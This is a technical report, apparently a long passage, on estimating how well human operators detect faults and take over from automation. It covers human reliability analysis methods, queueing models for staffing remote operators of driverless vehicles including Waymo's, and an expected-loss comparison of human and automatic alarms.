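To estimate what share of malfunctions a plant's operator will detect, a designer can begin with experiments in which people had other work to do. Gawron summarises one from 1996 in which people steered and managed fuel while watching for engine malfunctions. They detected 70% of the malfunctions when they monitored the engines themselves, but less than 40% when they supervised an automatic monitor. Pilots supervising the automatic monitor detected less than 60%.

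HSE's assumption that an operator fails one time in ten is therefore hard to defend for someone who supervises reliable automation while doing other work, though it is more reasonable for someone who responds to a clear and credible alarm. The plant's failure rate of 20% is plausible if the fault is easy to see and the operator has little else to do. If the operator is busy and the fault is hard to notice, 70% is plausible, which is close to the 67% missed by people with the steady computer in the complacency experiment. A designer could defend a range of 20% to 70%, but defending a single figure within it would require testing the plant's own operators with simulated faults.

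Detection could be worse than the top of the range, because nobody has measured it for a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours, and the experiments suggest that operators miss rare faults more often. The range covers only whether the operator notices the fault, not how quickly they deal with it afterwards.

The plant has about 0.88 faults a year. If the operator is the only one watching, missed faults cost between $175,000 and $613,000 a year. A device that caught every fault the operator missed, with no false alarms, would be worth buying at $100,000 a year but not at $700,000, wherever in its range the true miss rate lies. At $400,000 a year, it would be worth buying only if the operator misses more than about 46% of faults, so the owner would have to measure the miss rate before deciding.

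## Estimating how fast and how reliably a person takes over

After noticing a pressure fault at the hypothetical plant, the operator must still close the feed valve before the vessel reaches its limit. They may be too slow, misjudge what is happening or close the wrong valve. Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate the probability of such failures, mostly so that they can include it in a risk assessment alongside the failure rates of pumps and sensors. A human error probability is the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task under defined conditions.

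The methods differ in detail, but an estimate of a takeover generally goes through these steps:

1. Define the task, including what counts as success.
2. Find the time available.
3. Estimate how long people take, including the slow ones.
4. Estimate the chance of a wrong diagnosis or a wrong action, given enough time.
5. Adjust for conditions, such as a poor display or a tired operator.
6. Adjust for dependence, the tendency of one safeguard to fail when another has failed.

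### The task and the time available

The task "respond to the alarm" is too vague to analyse, because an operator who silences the alarm has responded to it. A usable definition would be that the operator closes the feed valve after the alarm sounds, and the pressure stops rising before it reaches the vessel's limit.

The current method of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), gives detailed rules for the timing. The time available starts when the operator gets the cue to act, not when the fault begins. If the vessel would reach its limit 200 seconds after the fault begins and the alarm sounds after 20 seconds, the operator has 180 seconds.

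The time required ends when the plant is safe. The NRC warns analysts not to count only the time to start the action. Cooling a reactor, for example, takes much longer than operating the controls that begin the cooling. At the plant, the time required includes hearing the alarm, checking the gauge, deciding, reaching the control and waiting for the valve to close.

### How response times spread

Some operators may run out of time even when the time available is well above what a typical operator needs, such as 180 seconds for a task that typically takes 60. NRC observes that most crews finish at around the same time, while a small number often need much longer.

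In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the response times follow a bell curve, so the times themselves have a long tail on the slow side. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory fitted four kinds of curve to the times nuclear operators took to complete actions, and the lognormal fitted best. NRC recommends the lognormal for the time required but doesn't insist on it. In a separate analysis of whether people could see a danger and flee within 60 seconds, NRC used an ordinary bell curve, which has no long tail.

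A lognormal distribution needs only a median and a spread parameter, σ. The share of operators who respond too late is:

share too late = 1 − Φ(ln(time available ÷ median) ÷ σ)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, which any spreadsheet can calculate. Suppose, for illustration, that the median at the plant is 60 seconds and σ is 0.8. The natural logarithm of 180 ÷ 60 is 1.10, and dividing by 0.8 gives 1.37. About 8% of the curve lies above 1.37, so about 8% of operators would respond too late.

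If a confusing display doubles the median to 120 seconds, the same calculation gives about a 31% chance that an operator finishes too late. The typical operator still has a minute to spare.

The spread matters even more than the median here. For an analyst who has only a single estimate of the response time, NRC offers a σ of 0.28, which comes from actions inside nuclear control rooms:

| Median response | Too late if σ is 0.8 | Too late if σ is 0.28 |
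|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 8% | 0.004% |
| 120 seconds | 31% | 7% |

The slowest one in twenty operators take at least 3.7 times the median if σ is 0.8, and at least 1.6 times if it is 0.28. Lowering σ from 0.8 to 0.28 changes the estimate in the first row from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 23,000, even though the median is the same. A designer who times five operators will get a reasonable median but learn almost nothing about the slow tail. NRC cautions that 0.28 may be too optimistic for actions outside the control room. The same may be true for a lone operator who is loading ingredients when the alarm sounds.

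The time available also varies, because pressure rises faster on some days than on others. If the median stays at 180 seconds with a spread of 0.3, the 8% chance of being late rises to 10%, which hardly matters, but the 0.004% chance rises to about 0.4%, roughly 85 times higher. NRC lets analysts enter a single value for the time available, but notes that this underestimates the chance of being late.

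### Errors of diagnosis and action

An operator with plenty of time can still do the wrong thing. The best-known older method for estimating the likelihood of such errors is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out in a draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. Bell and Swain (1983) later described in detail how to carry out a THERP analysis.

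A THERP analyst breaks the task into small steps and draws a tree that branches into success or error at each one. The handbook supplies estimated error probabilities for many kinds of step, and the analyst adjusts them for conditions such as stress. If the operator has a 1% chance of misreading the pressure gauge and a 0.5% chance of choosing the wrong valve, the chance of getting both steps right is 0.99 × 0.995, or about 98.5%. The error probability is therefore about 1.5%. The analyst can lower this estimate if the operator is likely to notice the mistake and correct it in time.

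Breaking a task down works well for turning valves and reading gauges, which people do in distinct steps. Working out what is wrong with a plant is harder to break down.

IDHEAS-ECA gives more weight to thinking. NRC divides a task into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams, and the task fails if any of the parts it needs fails. The analyst then considers 20 conditions that can affect performance. Three of them set a base error probability: how familiar the situation is, how good the information is and how complex the task is. The other 17, which include training, noise and fatigue, adjust it:

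error probability = base × (1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …) ÷ recovery factor

Each weight, w, is the error rate with the condition present divided by the rate without it. Suppose the base probability of misunderstanding the alarm is 0.01, interruptions have a weight of 3 and a poor display has a weight of 2. Adding w − 1 for each condition gives a probability of 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 1), or 0.04. Multiplying by the weights instead would give 0.06.

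The recovery factor accounts for people correcting their own mistakes. It is normally 1, which has no effect. NRC warns that a higher value may count these corrections twice, because its base figures already come from people who check their own work or each other's.

To finish the example, suppose the operator also has a 0.01 chance of missing the alarm and a 0.01 chance of closing the wrong valve. The three errors together have a probability of about 6%. The figure for missing the alarm assumes that the operator believes it, which is generous at a plant where only one alarm in 527 is real. IDHEAS-ECA combines errors and lateness like this:

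total = 1 − (1 − chance of error) × (1 − chance of being late)

With an 8% chance of being late, the total chance of failure is about 14%. If confusion doubles the median response time and has no other effect, the total is about 35%. But confusion would probably also cause more wrong diagnoses, so the analyst should increase the chance of a wrong diagnosis as well as the chance of being late. The calculation of lateness assumes that people work at a normal pace and leaves out the errors caused by rushing, so NRC counts time pressure as one of the conditions that increase errors.

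### When the backup fails too

Owners often add a second person to catch the first one's mistakes. If each fails one time in a hundred, both are likely to fail together more often than the one time in 10,000 that multiplying the two rates gives. This is because two people who look at the same faulty gauge tend to make the same mistake, and a junior operator may not want to contradict a senior one.

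THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that the second person fails once the first has failed. N is the second person's nominal error probability, meaning the figure that would apply if the first person's failure made no difference:

| Dependence | Chance that the second person fails | If N is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.06 |
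| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

Under high dependence, the second person is certain to repeat the failure half the time and has the nominal chance of failing the other half. The backup's error probability therefore rises from 0.01 to about 0.5, and both people fail about one time in 200 instead of one in 10,000. Even low dependence has a large effect, because the formula never gives less than 0.05, however good the second person is. An owner who wants a better backup therefore has to make the second person more independent, for example by providing a separate gauge.

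The analyst chooses the level of dependence by judgement, and this choice can affect the estimate more than everything else in it. The fractions in the formulas are also set by convention rather than measured. Yang and Park set out to revise them in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*.

### How well the predictions matched real crews

These methods can be tested by predicting how crews will perform and then watching them. An international group did this at a full-scale nuclear simulator in Halden, Norway, and summarised the results in NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014). Thirteen teams of analysts used various methods to predict how likely fourteen crews of licensed operators were to fail at particular actions. The people who assessed the predictions finished reviewing them before seeing the crews' results, and the people who analysed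 the crews' performance didn't see the predictions.

The crews faced two kinds of accident, each in an easier and a harder version. In one, a tube burst in a steam generator, and the crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. All 14 crews managed this in the easier version, but only 7 did in the harder version, where the radiation readings that normally help to identify the leak had failed.

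Even without the highest and lowest predictions for each action, the analysts' predictions differed by a factor of up to about 100 for the burst tube and about 10 or slightly more for the other accident, a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic, so a regulator can't count on any of them to err on the safe side.

Many teams also underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest actions, which are the ones a designer most needs to know about. Taken together, the teams' predictions ranked the four hardest burst-tube actions roughly correctly, but individual teams' predictions often did not.

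One cause was how analysts treated diagnosis. They often assumed that once a crew had opened the right procedure, it would follow it. In the harder version of the water-supply accident, two of the three water-level readings were wrong. Crews were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the supply that they didn't question the levels, and 7 of the 10 crews whose results could be used failed to start emergency cooling before the generators boiled dry.

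All seven of those crews went on to start the cooling before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most of the analysts had used a version of THERP's dependence model and predicted a higher chance of failure than this suggests. Under high dependence, each crew would have had about a 50% chance of failing again, and all seven would have succeeded less than 1% of the time. Under moderate dependence, all seven would have succeeded roughly one time in three, so the result can't rule that out.

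These crews had new information by their second chance because conditions in the plant had changed. Two people looking at the same gauge at the same moment don't have that advantage, so the result doesn't justify assuming they are independent. NRC has since developed a dependence model based on how the first failure changes the situation in which people take the next action.

In the Halden study, the effect of a method was hard to separate from the effect of the people using it. The NRC therefore supported a second study, published in 2016, at an American plant. Nine teams used four methods, with at least two teams per method. Unlike the Halden teams, these analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers. Only four crews took part, so the study is better evidence about analysts than about operators.

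The teams still disagreed significantly, but generally less than at Halden. The plant visits may have helped, and so may practice, because some analysts had taken part in both studies. Two teams using the same method sometimes arrived at similar probabilities but disagreed about how much of the risk came from diagnosis and how much from carrying out the action. An owner would then get conflicting advice about whether to improve the displays or the controls. The interviews didn't always bring the teams closer together, because they came away with different impressions of what the trainers had told them.

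Neither study tested IDHEAS-ECA, which came later. It addresses some of the weaknesses they found, particularly in analysing how people think during an accident, but that doesn't show that its probabilities are accurate.

### Credit for answering an alarm

Most chemical plants don't commission an analysis this detailed for every alarm. Their engineers commonly use layer of protection analysis, in which they multiply the frequency of a dangerous event by the failure probability of each independent safeguard. An operator's response to an alarm can count as one of these safeguards, commonly with a failure probability of 0.1, the same figure that HSE gives. Companies' rules differ, but the usual conditions are these:

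- The alarm doesn't share a sensor or other equipment with whatever caused the problem, or with another safeguard in the calculation.
- It is easy to recognise and calls for a specific action that the operator can carry out.
- Someone is always there to hear it, and a flood of other alarms won't bury it.
- The operator has enough time, often at least 10 minutes and more if they have to go out into the plant.
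- The owner trains operators in the response and tests the equipment regularly.

An analyst who can't show that these conditions hold gives the operator no credit, which means assuming that the operator always fails. The hypothetical plant's operator has three minutes, so they would normally get no credit. Their assumed chance of failure would then be 100%, rather than the 14% calculated earlier.

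The rule is crude, but engineers might prefer it because the calculated 14% depends on an estimated median response time. If the true median is twice as long, the figure becomes 35%. A similar mistake would matter much less if operators had longer to respond. An owner who thinks the rule is too harsh can time the plant's operators and do the fuller analysis.

The 0.1 usually covers the whole response, including the sensor and the alarm. The plant's alarm misses 5% of faults, so the operator could fail only about 5% of the time for the whole response to meet that target. With unlimited time, the operator in the example would still make an error about 6% of the time, so the response would narrowly miss the target.

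Dependence also matters when the same operator answers two alarms for the same fault. Multiplying the two failure probabilities, 0.1 by 0.1, gives 0.01, but this assumes the responses are independent. Under high dependence, THERP's formula gives 0.1 × 0.55, or 0.055, more than five times as high. Analysts therefore normally credit the same operator only once for a given accident.

### Whether the numbers are too uncertain to use

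The Halden results could lead an engineer to leave out the operator's error probability. Experts given the same description of a task produced estimates that differed by a factor of up to 100, and they tended to be too optimistic about the hardest tasks. Very small probabilities are also almost impossible to check. When all 14 crews succeed, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8, according to the NRC study's calculation. A guess can also do harm, because it looks like a measurement once it is in a spreadsheet next to a pump's failure rate.

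But a designer who leaves the number out still assumes a failure probability, without having to state or defend it. The assumed probability is zero if the calculation relies on the operator's response, and one if it gives the operator no credit.

In the burst-tube accident, half the crews failed in the harder version and none failed in the easier one, so assuming a failure probability of zero for the first or one for the second would have been badly wrong. An analyst who predicted a 5% failure rate for the harder version, ten times too low, would have estimated the expected loss at $50,000 per accident instead of $500,000, assuming $1 million per failure. That is a serious error, but a designer who left out operator failure would have estimated the loss at zero. A written assumption can also be tested, although the pilot responses assumed for the Boeing 737 MAX received decisive scrutiny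 only after two fatal crashes.

This is a good reason to write down a number, but not to trust it to the nearest percentage point. At the plant, a designer could do the rest of the calculation with both 14% and 35%, since nobody yet knows how confusing the display will be. The 1 in 23,000 chance of a late response is much less trustworthy, because it depends on the extreme end of a curve, where there are hardly any data. It would be safer to treat it as "rare" and check whether the design still makes sense if the true figure is 1 in 100.

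Part of the value of the analysis is that it can uncover problems the owner can fix, whatever the probability. For example, an analyst might realise that two faulty gauges could hide a falling water level.

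## Working out how many operators are needed

At the hypothetical plant, checking one vessel's false pressure alarms takes about 2% of an operator's time, so 35 such vessels would keep one operator busy about 70% of the time. One operator would still not be enough, because each check takes 24 minutes and an operator has only three minutes to deal with a real fault. When a real alarm sounded, the operator would already be checking another one about seven times out of ten, and would usually still be busy when the three minutes ran out. The operator couldn't put the real alarm first, because it sounds like all the others.

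The number of operators needed depends on how long a request can wait as well as on how much work there is. This applies to any system that occasionally needs a human operator, including a driverless taxi.

### Why waits grow so steeply

Engineers treat staffing as a queue. If 84 requests arrive in an hour and each takes 30 seconds, they add up to 42 minutes of work. For one operator, that is a utilisation of 70%, meaning that tasks take up 70% of the operator's time. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard approximation for one operator working alone is:

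average wait = time per request × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

The wait grows steeply because the formula divides by the operator's spare time, which approaches zero as utilisation nears 100%. An operator with little spare time takes a very long time to clear a backlog that built up by chance.

Several operators can share one queue. Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, sizes such a pool with the Erlang C formula, which call centres use. With m operators, of whom a are busy on average:

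X = (aᵐ ÷ m!) × m ÷ (m − a)

chance of waiting = X ÷ (X + the sum of aⁱ ÷ i! for i from 0 to m − 1)

average wait = chance of waiting × time per request ÷ (m − a)

For 30-second requests, the two calculations give very different waits:

| Utilisation | Average wait, one operator alone | Average wait, pool of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | almost none |
| 70% | 70 seconds | almost none |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | 1 second |
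| 95% | 9.5 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 99% | 50 minutes | 39 seconds |

A shared pool of operators does better than separate queues because someone is nearly always free, whereas with separate queues one operator can sit idle while another falls behind. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) applies pooling to vehicles joining a motorway, replacing the queue at each on-ramp with a single queue for a central team. The designer then chooses the smallest team that keeps the risk of a shortage below a set limit.

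In a very large pool of operators, even a strict limit on the failure rate adds little to the staff needed. Goodall estimated that if every vehicle in the United States drove itself and needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours, 19,072 people would be needed across all shifts. Tightening the acceptable failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion added only 6.3% to that number. The estimate is far more sensitive to how often vehicles need help and for how long.

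### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Researchers who study drones and robots use a simpler measure called fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can control. It depends on how long a vehicle can run unattended and how long the operator then has to spend on it:

fan-out = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1

A drone that flies alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention gives a fan-out of 11. But an operator with 11 such drones has no spare time, so in practice drones would be left waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the waiting time to the attention time. If each drone also waits a minute for attention, the fan-out falls from 11 to 6.

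One experiment measured how long drones waited for their operator's attention. Its 12 participants, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. A drone waited either because the operator was busy with another or because the operator hadn't noticed it needed attention. Failure to notice caused most of the waiting, averaging 264 seconds compared with 35 seconds for queueing. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one operator can control, by between 36% and 67%, depending on which of four decision aids people used.

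The 36% cut came with the most automated aid, which armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. A less automated aid showed upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. People using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones already in trouble. Only three people used each aid, so the percentages are rough. Even so, a designer who calculates capacity from task times alone will probably overestimate it.

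The result also explains why published limits vary so much. Someone who has to spot trouble can handle far fewer vehicles than someone who waits for a call. In an experiment at Coventry University, 24 people watched between three and nine simulated driverless cars and passed any that needed help to a colleague. The researchers concluded that five cars per person was workable. An operator who drives the vehicle remotely can handle fewer still. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) includes a case in which 125 remote drivers replace 250 truck drivers, with the saving coming from the gaps between trips.

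If the vehicle alerts the operator to a problem, the operator no longer has to spot it and can supervise many more vehicles. This works only for problems the vehicle can detect.

### The 70% limit

Designers often plan for a utilisation of no more than 70%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly when utilisation exceeded that level. In one of them, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight, and both their performance and their awareness of the situation were much worse with 16. The researchers compared this result with findings on air traffic controllers, who do worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

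*Concepts of Operations for Autonomous Vehicle Dispatch Operations* (Cummings, Li and colleagues, 2020) adds a lower limit of 30%, below which people become bored and distracted. The sources it cites for the 30–70% range include drone simulations and a 1908 study of how mice form habits. None of this evidence shows that performance drops suddenly at 70% in every job, and answering short queries from taxis is a very different task from redirecting missiles.

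They applied the band to a simulated dispatch centre for a toll road in North Carolina. One dispatcher was already busy 76% of the time. Adding a few tasks involving automated vehicles raised this to 82%, and tripling those tasks raised it to 93%, or 97% in an emergency such as a hurricane. Hiring a second dispatcher only for the automated vehicles left the first busy 76% of the time and the second 15%. When the two shared the work, each was busy about 54% of the time, which is within the band. Working dispatchers checked the model of the existing job, but the workload from automated vehicles was an assumption.

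Queueing gives a separate reason to keep utilisation near 70%. According to the table above, a pool of 70 people could run at 95% utilisation with an average wait of five seconds, but a 6% rise in demand would then make requests arrive faster than people could answer them. At 70% utilisation, demand could rise by about 43% before that happened.

### Waymo's remote agents

Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or 43 vehicles per agent. Keeping 70 posts filled around the clock takes roughly 350 employees, assuming five per post, as for the plant.

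Waymo says the agents don't drive the vehicles or watch them continuously. When a vehicle meets something ambiguous, it sends a question, an agent sends back advice, and the driving software decides whether to use it. The questions range from whether a car is clean to how it should get around an obstacle. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey that month, Waymo said that an exchange typically lasts only seconds, after which the agent returns to a shared pool. It also said that the software resolves the vast majority of questions before an agent replies.

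Other companies report lower ratios. Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish trade publication, gives 40 vehicles per operator for the Chinese company WeRide, up from 10 a year earlier, and 20 for Pony AI. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide has three vehicles per operator. A higher ratio lowers the labour cost per taxi, but it doesn't necessarily mean better software, because a company can also raise its ratio by letting vehicles wait longer for an operator.

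To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know how often vehicles send requests. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, and all refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo told him that the rate per mile had fallen materially but that the figures were trade secrets.

Without those figures, we have to assume something. Suppose a request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time and the agents are busy 70% of the time:

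- Agents busy on average: 70 × 0.7 = 49
- Requests answered: 49 × 2 = 98 a minute, or 5,880 an hour
- Requests per vehicle: 5,880 ÷ 3,000 = about 2 an hour

Waymo also reports more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour, so the calculation would imply two or three requests per ride. That seems high for vehicles that resolve most problems without an agent's help, and the agents may well have more spare time than it assumes.

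Goodall's assumed rate of one five-minute request per vehicle every 397 hours looks much too low for this service. At that rate, all 3,000 vehicles would keep less than one agent busy. Goodall had no better data, so he took the rate from reports of test drivers switching off the automation, which wouldn't include passenger questions about things like a dirty seat.

The average length of a request matters too, and a few long requests can raise it considerably. After a Waymo vehicle hit a child in Santa Monica, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the vehicle to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). If one request in a hundred took 30 minutes instead of 30 seconds, the average would rise to about 48 seconds and utilisation would rise from 70% to 111%. Waymo has a specialist team handle collisions, which keeps them from delaying short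 questions, but its figure of 70 agents includes that team.

### When many vehicles need help at once

Now suppose that demand triples. Requests arrive at 294 a minute, but 70 agents can answer only 140, so about 150 more vehicles join the queue each minute. The outcome depends heavily on how busy the agents were beforehand:

| Normal utilisation | Normal requests per vehicle-hour | After demand triples |
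|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8 | Agents keep up, at 90% utilisation |
| 50% | 1.4 | Queue grows by 70 a minute |
| 70% | 2.0 | Queue grows by about 150 a minute |

The queue can't grow for ever, because a waiting vehicle doesn't send new requests. If vehicles stop until they get an answer, the last case settles with about 1,570 of the 3,000 waiting or getting help. Each one then waits nearly 11 minutes for a 30-second answer.

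Something like this happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of the city. The traffic lights went out, and more than 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three vehicles directly obstructed the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

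Waymo explained the cause in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests and a backlog, and some vehicles held up traffic while they waited. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge had also slowed its answers to the first-responder hotline. It wouldn't tell the city its ratio of remote operators to vehicles or how long the stalled vehicles had blocked the streets.

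The number of stalled vehicles is close to the 1,570 in the example only by coincidence, because the example spreads the extra demand over the whole fleet, whereas the blackout affected one city. If half the fleet was there, those vehicles would have had to send requests five times as often as usual for total demand to triple. Under the same assumptions, each would have sent a request about every six minutes, which is plausible for a taxi crossing one dark junction after another.

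Planning for a busy day wouldn't necessarily have prevented the backlog. Goodall tested a surge by adding a million vehicles to the night-time peak across the United States. More than half the requests had to wait, but only for about 8 seconds on average. The added vehicles needed help no more often than usual and at different times from one another, whereas in a blackout vehicles need help at the same time and for the same reason. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that Goodall's 19,072 operators couldn't serve 147,000 simultaneous requests. The actual shortfall would be larger, because most of those operators would be off shift.

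A smaller burst can also cause delays without changing the daily average. If 500 vehicles sent requests at once, the last would wait more than three minutes, and Waymo's agents, at 70% utilisation, would need about 11 minutes to get back to normal. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) calculates staffing for driverless taxis assuming that requests arrive in groups, a method that suits a power cut better than the standard formula does.

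The order in which agents answer requests also matters. Smith says in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that companies often lack good systems for sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many, which can cause worse delays than the shortage of staff alone. Some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so helping the one at the back of a jam could achieve nothing. Smith was speculating about the cause in Waymo's case, but the company has since told the city it has introduced a form of triage.

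An owner could keep enough agents on duty for the worst day. Waymo would need 210 to keep utilisation at 70% if demand tripled, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. Waymo is instead giving its vehicles information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, which should reduce requests. Its competitor Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and can bring in more, transfer work to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. If demand tripled, Waymo would have to withdraw 2,000 of its 3,000 vehicles to bring utilisation back to 70%. It would need to do this early, because a vehicle already stuck at a junction may need an agent's help to leave.

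### Transmission delay and wrong answers

The connection delay is tiny compared with the waits in these queues. Markey's office found average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures. Waymo's were 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, who make up about half the total. The worst cases were 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility, a shuttle company.

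Delay matters much more when the operator is steering, as it did for the drone on a slow video link. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a delay limit for remote advice. Tesla gave no delay figures, although it lets its operators drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. At that speed, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

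Companies whose remote operators only advise their vehicles say the vehicles stay safe even if no operator replies. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that one of Aurora's driverless trucks would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The San Francisco blackout suggests that safety depends on where the vehicle stops. A taxi stopped at a junction may be safe for its passengers but block an ambulance.

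A prompt answer can also be wrong. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo vehicle with nobody on board stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the vehicle sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Michigan, who answered "No". The vehicle then drove past the bus, which is illegal in Texas. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes. A month earlier, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. The investigators haven't yet determined the probable cause, and Talk1370, a local radio station, reports that they are also looking into another case from March 25.

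Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely, because the vehicle had stopped for the bus before it sent the question. The office's stronger objection is that the companies say their vehicles will reject unsafe advice, but this one followed it. A vehicle that requests help because it can't detect whether a bus's signals are active is poorly equipped to detect a wrong answer.

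No federal standards cover remote assistance, according to the senator's office, so each company decides how many agents to employ and how long a vehicle may wait. Waymo's ratio may have changed since February. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the company was deploying vehicles in 15 US cities and still expanding.

The queueing formulas count a wrong answer as a completed request. At 5,880 requests an hour, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 14 wrong answers a day, though many would be harmless. Waymo could have a second agent confirm the answers to risky requests, such as whether it is legal to pass a bus. If one request in ten needed confirming and each confirmation took as long as the original answer, the company would need 77 agents on duty instead of 70 to stay at 70% utilisation. The second agent would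 add less protection than the error rate implies if both agents saw the same unclear picture, because they could misread it in the same way.

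## Comparing human, automatic and combined designs by expected loss

The hypothetical plant's automatic alarm misses 5% of pressure faults and the operator misses 20%, but the alarm raises five times as many false alarms. To choose between them, the owner has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one more fault. Sheridan and Parasuraman proposed using expected value. The designer calculates the average long-run loss for the alarm and for the operator, then chooses the one with the smaller loss.

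### The criterion

For one hour of running, the calculation is:

expected loss = p × m × C_miss + (1 − p) × f × C_false

Here p is the chance of a fault in that hour, m is the share of faults the watcher misses, and f is the share of fault-free hours with a false alarm. C_miss and C_false are the costs of a missed fault and a false alarm. The loss is the chance of a missed fault times its cost, plus the chance of a false alarm times its cost.

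Sheridan and Parasuraman also count the benefits of correct decisions. A designer can include these by setting the cost of each error to the difference between its outcome and that of the correct decision. If catching a fault still cost $50,000 in lost production, C_miss would be $950,000 instead of $1,000,000.

With one fault in 1,000 hours, the operator's misses cost 0.001 × 0.20 × $1,000,000, or $200 an hour, and the false alarms add about $10. The same sum for the alarm gives $50 and $50:

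| Expected loss per hour | 1 fault in 1,000 hours | 1 fault in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | $210 | $30 |
| Automatic alarm | $100 | $55 |

The order reverses because rarer faults leave fewer to miss, while the alarm still sounds falsely in 5% of hours. The two losses are equal when:

p ÷ (1 − p) = (alarm's f − operator's f) × C_false ÷ ((operator's m − alarm's m) × C_miss)

At the plant, the break-even fault rate is (0.04 × $1,000) ÷ (0.15 × $1,000,000), or 1 in 3,750. The alarm is cheaper if faults are more frequent than that, and the operator is cheaper if they are rarer. There is a break-even rate only because the alarm misses fewer faults while the operator raises fewer false alarms. If the alarm also raised fewer false alarms, it would be cheaper at any fault rate.

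The cost of a miss matters as much as the fault rate. If a missed fault cost $10 million, the break-even rate would fall to 1 in 37,500, and the alarm would have the lower expected loss at both rates in the table.

For very rare faults, it can be cheaper not to monitor for them. With one fault in 100,000 hours, ignoring every fault costs $10 an hour, the operator's mistakes cost $12 and the alarm's mistakes cost about $50. These figures leave out wages and equipment, which the owner has to add before choosing a design.

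### Why neither watcher is a constant

With one fault in 10,000 hours, the operator's expected loss is $25 an hour lower than the alarm's, provided the operator still misses only 20% of faults. But people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. If the operator's miss rate rises to 60%, the expected loss becomes $60 + $10, or $70 an hour, and the alarm is the better choice. An owner who had assumed a constant 20% miss rate would have chosen the operator, costing an extra $15 an hour, or about $131,000 a year.

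The operator and the alarm have the same expected loss when the operator misses 45% of faults. The experiments on monitoring supported a range of 20% to 70%, so we can't tell from them which has the lower expected loss at this plant.

The reason for the increase in misses also matters. An operator who demands stronger evidence because faults are rare misses more of them but raises fewer false alarms, which can lower the total loss, whereas an operator who has stopped paying attention misses more faults with no offsetting benefit.

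The alarm's figures can change too, because the designer can adjust its threshold. To compare two watchers fairly, it helps to separate how well each can tell a fault from normal running, called sensitivity, from how readily each reports one. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula for sensitivity, written d′:

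d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of fault-free hours with a false alarm)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. The operator's d′ is 3.17 and the alarm's is 3.29, so the alarm is slightly better at telling faults from normal running. It still costs more than the operator at the lower fault rate because its threshold is suited to a higher rate. If the designer raised the threshold until false alarms occurred in about 1% of hours, the alarm would miss 17% of faults and cost about $27 an hour, compared with $30 for the operator.

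### Requiring agreement or accepting either report

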